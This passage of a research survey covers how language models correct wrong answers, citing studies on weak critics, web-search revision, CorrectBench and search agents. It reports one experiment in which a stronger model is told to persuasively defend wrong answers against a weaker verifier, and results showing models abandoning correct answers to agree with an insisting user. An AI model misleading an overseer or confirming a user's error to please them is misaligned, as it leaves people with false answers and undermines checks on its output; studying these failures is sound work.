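The critics in the last two rows had the same amount of training, so the difference of 1.3 to 2.1 points between them comes from the second reward. Most of the improvement came from rewarding correct verdicts, probably because the critic's verdicts decide which answers get revised. The second reward made almost no difference for a critic built on a reasoning model.

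In these tests the critic and the reviser came from the same 14-billion-parameter model. Tang and colleagues also used the reasoning critic on answers from models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, but only to remove answers from a majority vote, not to guide revisions. For QwQ-32B, filtering 32 answers this way raised accuracy by 1.5 points over a plain vote. This shows that a smaller model's verdicts can help a larger one, but it doesn't test whether the smaller model's comments would help the larger one revise its answers.

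### When the small model also decides what to revise

The weak critics in the June study never had to decide whether an answer needed revision. That decision limited Llama-2-13B's self-correction in *Small Language Models Need Strong Verifiers to Self-Correct Reasoning*, where Zhang and colleagues also trained Gemma-7B to revise its own answers. The table shows Gemma's accuracy under each method of choosing which answers to revise.

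| Test | First answer | Gemma chose | GPT-4 chose | Answer key chose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 36.3% | 36.7% | 42.5% | 47.4% |
| Easy MATH problems | 27.1% | 27.1% | 39.2% | 44.2% |
| QASC (science questions) | 65.0% | 65.2% | 72.8% | 77.3% |

With the same reviser in each case, Gemma's choices raised scores by at most 0.4 points on these tests, while GPT-4's choices raised them by an average of 8.3 points across all five tests in the study.

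A generally stronger model isn't always better at choosing which answers to revise. Another experiment started from an improved version of Llama-2-13B that solved 42.7% of GSM8K. Accuracy rose to 42.8% with the model's own trained verifier and to 46.3% with GPT-4, but fell to 31.5% with GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 did better than the small verifier on a standard measure of verdict quality, but that measure doesn't show the advantage the small verifier gained from being tuned to request a revision only when it was confident enough for revision to help.

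### When the stronger model argues back

A weak evaluator may also face a stronger model that defends its answer. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) told Claude Sonnet 4.6 to defend a wrong option on each GPQA Diamond question while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 challenged it. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs, and in 18 when the researchers also told Sonnet that its opponent was a smaller model and to keep its defence convincing.

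Haiku accepted wrong answers more often when Sonnet's mistakes were sincere. In the deliberate case, Sonnet had received the correct answers and defended a wrong one on every question, including easy ones where Haiku could often see the fault. When Sonnet tried to answer correctly, its 47 wrong first answers came from questions it found hard, and Haiku accepted 7 of them (15%) without a change. On 513 much harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 134 of Sonnet's 417 wrong first answers (32%) but only 24 of its 96 right ones (25%). By the earlier odds formula, Haiku's acceptance multiplied the odds that an answer was right by about 4.5 on GPQA Diamond and by 0.8 on the harder test, where acceptance was, if anything, slight evidence that the answer was wrong.

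*Trust but Verify* (2026), the source of the sincere runs, suggests that the reversal happens because a verifier needs some knowledge of the subject to challenge an answer. On very hard questions, Haiku may challenge the answers it partly understands and accept those it can't assess. The evidence for a true reversal is weak, because the difference is small and could be due to chance.

A more capable verifier did better in a related comparison on GPQA Diamond, where Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the answers in both cases. When the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the verifier, the answers it accepted unchanged were right 6.6 percentage points more often than the rest. With GPT-5.5-pro as the verifier, the difference was 17.3 points. GPT-5.5-pro also questioned the answering model for an average of 14.3 rounds, compared with 1.9 for Flash-Lite, so the extra rounds may account for some of its success.

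## Correcting a wrong answer when outside evidence is supplied

An evaluator that can look things up or run a program can use evidence beyond its own reasoning. Kamoi and colleagues reviewed research up to 2024 and concluded that correction works well when such outside feedback is reliable. They argue that models can usually revise an answer once they get good feedback, but that producing good feedback is difficult. This fits the failures Huang and colleagues found when models had no feedback.

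The survey also warns that a comparison is unfair if a system searches the web only when it corrects an answer. Any improvement may just show that searching helps, and the model could have searched before it answered. Running code to check an answer doesn't raise this problem, because a program has to exist before anyone can run it.

### Checking from memory and checking with a search engine

*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala et al., 2023) introduced a method that uses no outside information. The model writes a draft, writes questions to check its facts, answers them, and then writes a final version. For example, ChatGPT included Hillary Clinton in a list of politicians born in New York, but when asked where she was born, it answered Chicago. On similar list questions, about 17% of the names Llama 65B gave were right, but it answered about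 70% of the separate checking questions correctly.

The method works more by deleting false statements than by replacing them. In biographies, its best version raised the share of supported facts from 55.9% to 71.4%, but the average number of facts fell from 16.6 to 12.3. The biographies therefore averaged about 9 supported facts both before and after correction, while unsupported facts fell from about 7 to between 3 and 4.

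*RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) adds a web search to the correction process. A model writes search queries about the claims in a text, and a ranking program picks the most relevant passage for each query. The model then checks whether the text and the passage agree, and edits the text only if they don't, changing as little as possible. In one example, the text says that a sleeper's nose switches between nostrils every 45 minutes. The search finds a passage that says about two hours, and the model changes only the figure in the text. Gao and colleagues point out that a claim can agree with its source and still be false.

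### CorrectBench

In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared these and other methods on a benchmark called CorrectBench. On the three tests they considered hardest, they also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet revise separate sets of wrong and right answers. They call the recovery rate the "correction rate" and the harm rate the "misjudgment rate".

| Test | Recovery, Chain-of-Verification | Recovery, RARR | Harm, Chain-of-Verification | Harm, RARR |
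|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 31.6% | 30.7% | 8.1% | 5.5% |
| AQUA (mathematics word problems) | 36.0% | 49.3% | 8.0% | 4.3% |
| HotpotQA (questions that need several facts) | 52.1% | 51.3% | 6.7% | 4.5% |
| Overall | 40.8% | 47.1% | 7.5% | 4.5% |

At the overall rates, Chain-of-Verification would raise accuracy if fewer than 84% of the first answers were right, and RARR would do so if fewer than 91% were.

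RARR did better overall, but probably not because of the facts it found. Its whole lead in recovery comes from AQUA, where web search helps little. On HotpotQA, where search should help most, it corrected slightly fewer answers than the other method. RARR's lower harm rate may come from its rule of changing a text only when a source contradicts it. In the benchmark's main results, which average over many models, both methods raised accuracy by a mean of 6.3 points across seven tests.

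The rates are uncertain. Tie and colleagues drew about 100 random questions from each dataset and then removed some they considered outliers or irrelevant, which could shift the rates in either direction. They give no error bars. The answers also seem to come from several models, so Claude may have been correcting errors that weaker models made.

The published examples raise further doubts. In one Chain-of-Verification example, the model has to check that a cake costs 6 euros. The original question states this price, but the model answers the checking question without seeing the original, and says it can't confirm the price. In the RARR example, the first answer is already right, and the space for the revised text contains only "Default revision text".

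### Feedback that models don't use

Good feedback doesn't guarantee a correction. Don-Yehiya and colleagues supplemented their planted errors with 1,000 examples that were more natural. Feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for the large reviser and from 26% to 53% for the small one. The small reviser gained more, but still failed almost half the time after being told what was wrong.

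Jiang and colleagues looked at the questions that Claude 3.7 still got wrong after ten rounds of comments from a model that knew the answers. They had o4-mini sort these failures by cause. On four tests, it attributed 63% to 100% of them to Claude not using clear and accurate feedback. On multiple-choice questions, models often stayed with one or two options even after being told these were wrong. Performance improved when the researchers sampled 25 answers at a time and discarded any the model had already tried, but it still fell short of what full use of the feedback would allow.

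The comments in that study did not include the final answer, so a model that ignored them may have lacked the fact it needed. A stricter test is to give the model a source that contains the answer.

### Finding the source, reading it and finishing

Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) ran such a test in November in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* A search agent is a model that can search a collection of documents and open pages before answering. It can fail to correct an error because it never finds the right page, finds the page but doesn't open it, or reads the passage and still doesn't give a correct answer.

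The researchers used BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 questions that each need several pieces of information. It comes with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, and people had marked which ones contain the answers. Each model first answered from memory. The researchers then put one of its wrong answers back into the conversation, either as an earlier answer or as the user's belief.

Finding more pages did little by itself to improve accuracy. When each search returned 20 results instead of five, the agents found 8.6 percentage points more of the pages that contain the answer, but their accuracy rose by only 0.5 points (95% confidence interval −5.0 to 6.0).

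In a smaller experiment with 25 or 26 questions per agent, the researchers either placed a page with the answer at the top of the first results or put the decisive passage directly into the model's context. These are the changes in accuracy compared with unaided search:

| Help given | Nemotron | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Right page at the top of the first results | +10.0 points | +22.0 points |
| Decisive passage in the model's context | +26.0 points | +57.1 points |

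Putting the right page first helped less than delivering the passage because the agents opened a decisive source in fewer than half of those attempts. Delivering the passage also beat delivering an irrelevant one, by 22.4 points for Nemotron and 51.0 for Qwen3.5, so the passage's content mattered.

Nemotron also returned no answer in 19 of 51 attempts where the decisive passage was in its context from the start, because it kept searching until it reached the limit of 20 rounds. When it gave a readable answer, it was right 21 times out of 26. With the same passages and no search tools, it was right in 93 of 104 cases. The tools evidently made it harder for this model to stop. Part of the gap comes from grading, because the program rejected answers in bold type. Accepting them would raise the number of right answers from 21 to 25.

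### A wrong answer next to the evidence

Pagadala and colleagues replaced the search tools with passages they supplied, to isolate the effect of the earlier wrong answer. They tested four open models on 709 questions in 26,665 combinations of model, question, evidence and wording. The "complete" evidence was up to 3,000 words from the relevant documents and always included the answer. Each model saw the same passages in the same order with and without its earlier wrong answer.

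In one version, the assistant had confidently stated the wrong answer in an earlier turn. In another, the user claimed to be certain of it and asked the model to confirm it. The table shows how many right answers each model lost and gained when the wrong answer was added to complete evidence.

| Model | Questions | Confident assistant: lost / gained | Net change | Insisting user: lost / gained | Net change |
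|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | 523 | 102 / 18 | −16.1 points | 179 / 7 | −32.9 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | 493 | 17 / 7 | −2.0 points | 67 / 5 | −12.6 points |
| Gemma 4 | 542 | 7 / 1 | −1.1 points | 14 / 1 | −2.4 points |
| Qwen3.5 | 285 | 10 / 10 | 0.0 points | 19 / 9 | −3.5 points |

The net change is a better guide than the number of losses, because each model answered only once per condition and with some randomness. Qwen3.5's ten losses and ten gains may be due to that randomness alone. Nemotron's losses outnumber its gains by far too much to be chance. It answered these questions correctly when given only the passages, but incorrectly when a wrong answer was included with them.

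Size doesn't explain why Nemotron did so much worse, since it has 30 billion parameters, Gemma has 31 billion and Qwen3.5 has 35 billion. The models answered different sets of questions, but on the 122 they shared, Nemotron still repeated the confident wrong answer 25 times, compared with 4 times for Qwen3.5, 3 for gpt-oss and 1 for Gemma.

### Adopting the error, abstaining, or making another one

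Nemotron answered 383 questions correctly when it was not shown a wrong answer. It switched to the wrong answer on 82 of these when the assistant had stated it confidently, and on 166 when the user insisted on it. Nemotron also lost another 20 correct answers in the first case and 13 in the second. Nearly all of these must have become other wrong answers, because it almost never abstained.

gpt-oss mostly responded differently to the same insistence. It had answered 468 questions correctly and abandoned its answer on 67 of them. It abstained on 34 of these, adopted the user's answer on 19, gave another wrong answer on 12 and gave no single answer on two. Abstaining is less misleading than adopting the user's wrong answer because it warns the user that something is unresolved, instead of appearing to confirm the error independently.

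The insisting user also asked the model to confirm the claim, and a model that declined could count as abstaining. This version therefore differed from the assistant's own claim in speaker, wording and request. Those combined differences may explain why it did more damage, even though Tsui found that models correct an error more readily when it comes from the user. In search runs that used identical wording for both speakers, there was no overall difference in how often the models adopted the error.

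Weaker evidence gave the wrong answer much more influence. This is how often the four models repeated the assistant's confident error when they committed to an answer:

| Evidence supplied | Answers that repeated the error |
|---|---|
| None | 95.2% |
| On the topic, but without the answer | 81.8% |
| Relevant documents that lack the answer | 53.2% |
| Complete | 9.2% |

Outside evidence mostly helps models correct wrong answers, and a wrong answer sways them most when the evidence is thin. Seeing a wrong answer can also lead a model to repeat it where it had sensibly abstained. Gemma abstained on 383 questions when the passages were on the topic but lacked the answer. When it was also shown a confident wrong answer, it adopted that answer on 160 of them.

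How the evidence is presented may also matter. In a smaller study with short, decisive excerpts, none of 180 responses from five models repeated the wrong answer. However, the assistant in that study had stated the wrong answer only as a guess, which probably weakened its influence.

Grading errors can make it look as though showing a model the wrong answer makes it less likely to answer correctly. In a synthetic test with a small model, the grading program marked 154 of 400 answers right when the model was not shown the wrong answer, and none of 400 when it was. All 800 answers were actually right. The program had rejected answers that ended with a source label, which the model added more often when it was shown the wrong answer.

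### Keeping the wrong answer out of view

Hiding a wrong answer from a model may stop that answer from drawing it away from the evidence. Dhuliawala and colleagues noticed that models tend to repeat false statements from their own drafts. When the model answered its checking questions without access to the draft, 63.7% of the facts in its biographies were supported, compared with 60.8% when it could see the draft. Ni found a much larger difference in the same direction, with Qwen3.5-27B accepting a correct option far less often when its own wrong solution was in the conversation.

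*Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (Diehl and Lim, September 2026) applied the idea to agents that collect documents. The agent reads and takes notes, but a fresh call to the same model writes the final answer. That call receives only the question and the exact text of the sources, without the agent's notes or provisional answer. In one example, the agent had to name the aunt of Humphrey, 2nd Earl of Buckingham. It collected sources stating that his mother was Eleanor de Bohun and that Mary de Bohun was Eleanor's sister, but it proposed a wrong answer. The fresh call answered correctly.

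Diehl and Lim tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 Mini on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. Their method scored 8.3 to 32.8 points higher than an ordinary agent on a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, and 1.1 to 15.9 points higher than Reflexion, which had up to five attempts at each question and used the answer key to determine when to stop. Their method needed fewer than five model calls per question, compared with about 12 for Reflexion.

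Hiding the provisional answer can't be credited with the whole gain over the ordinary agent, because the new method differed in other ways. It also kept lists of what the agent had established and still needed, and it allowed six turns for reading plus a separate final call, while the ordinary agent had to read and answer within six turns. The final call receives only what the agent has collected, so it can't supply a fact from a page the agent never opened.
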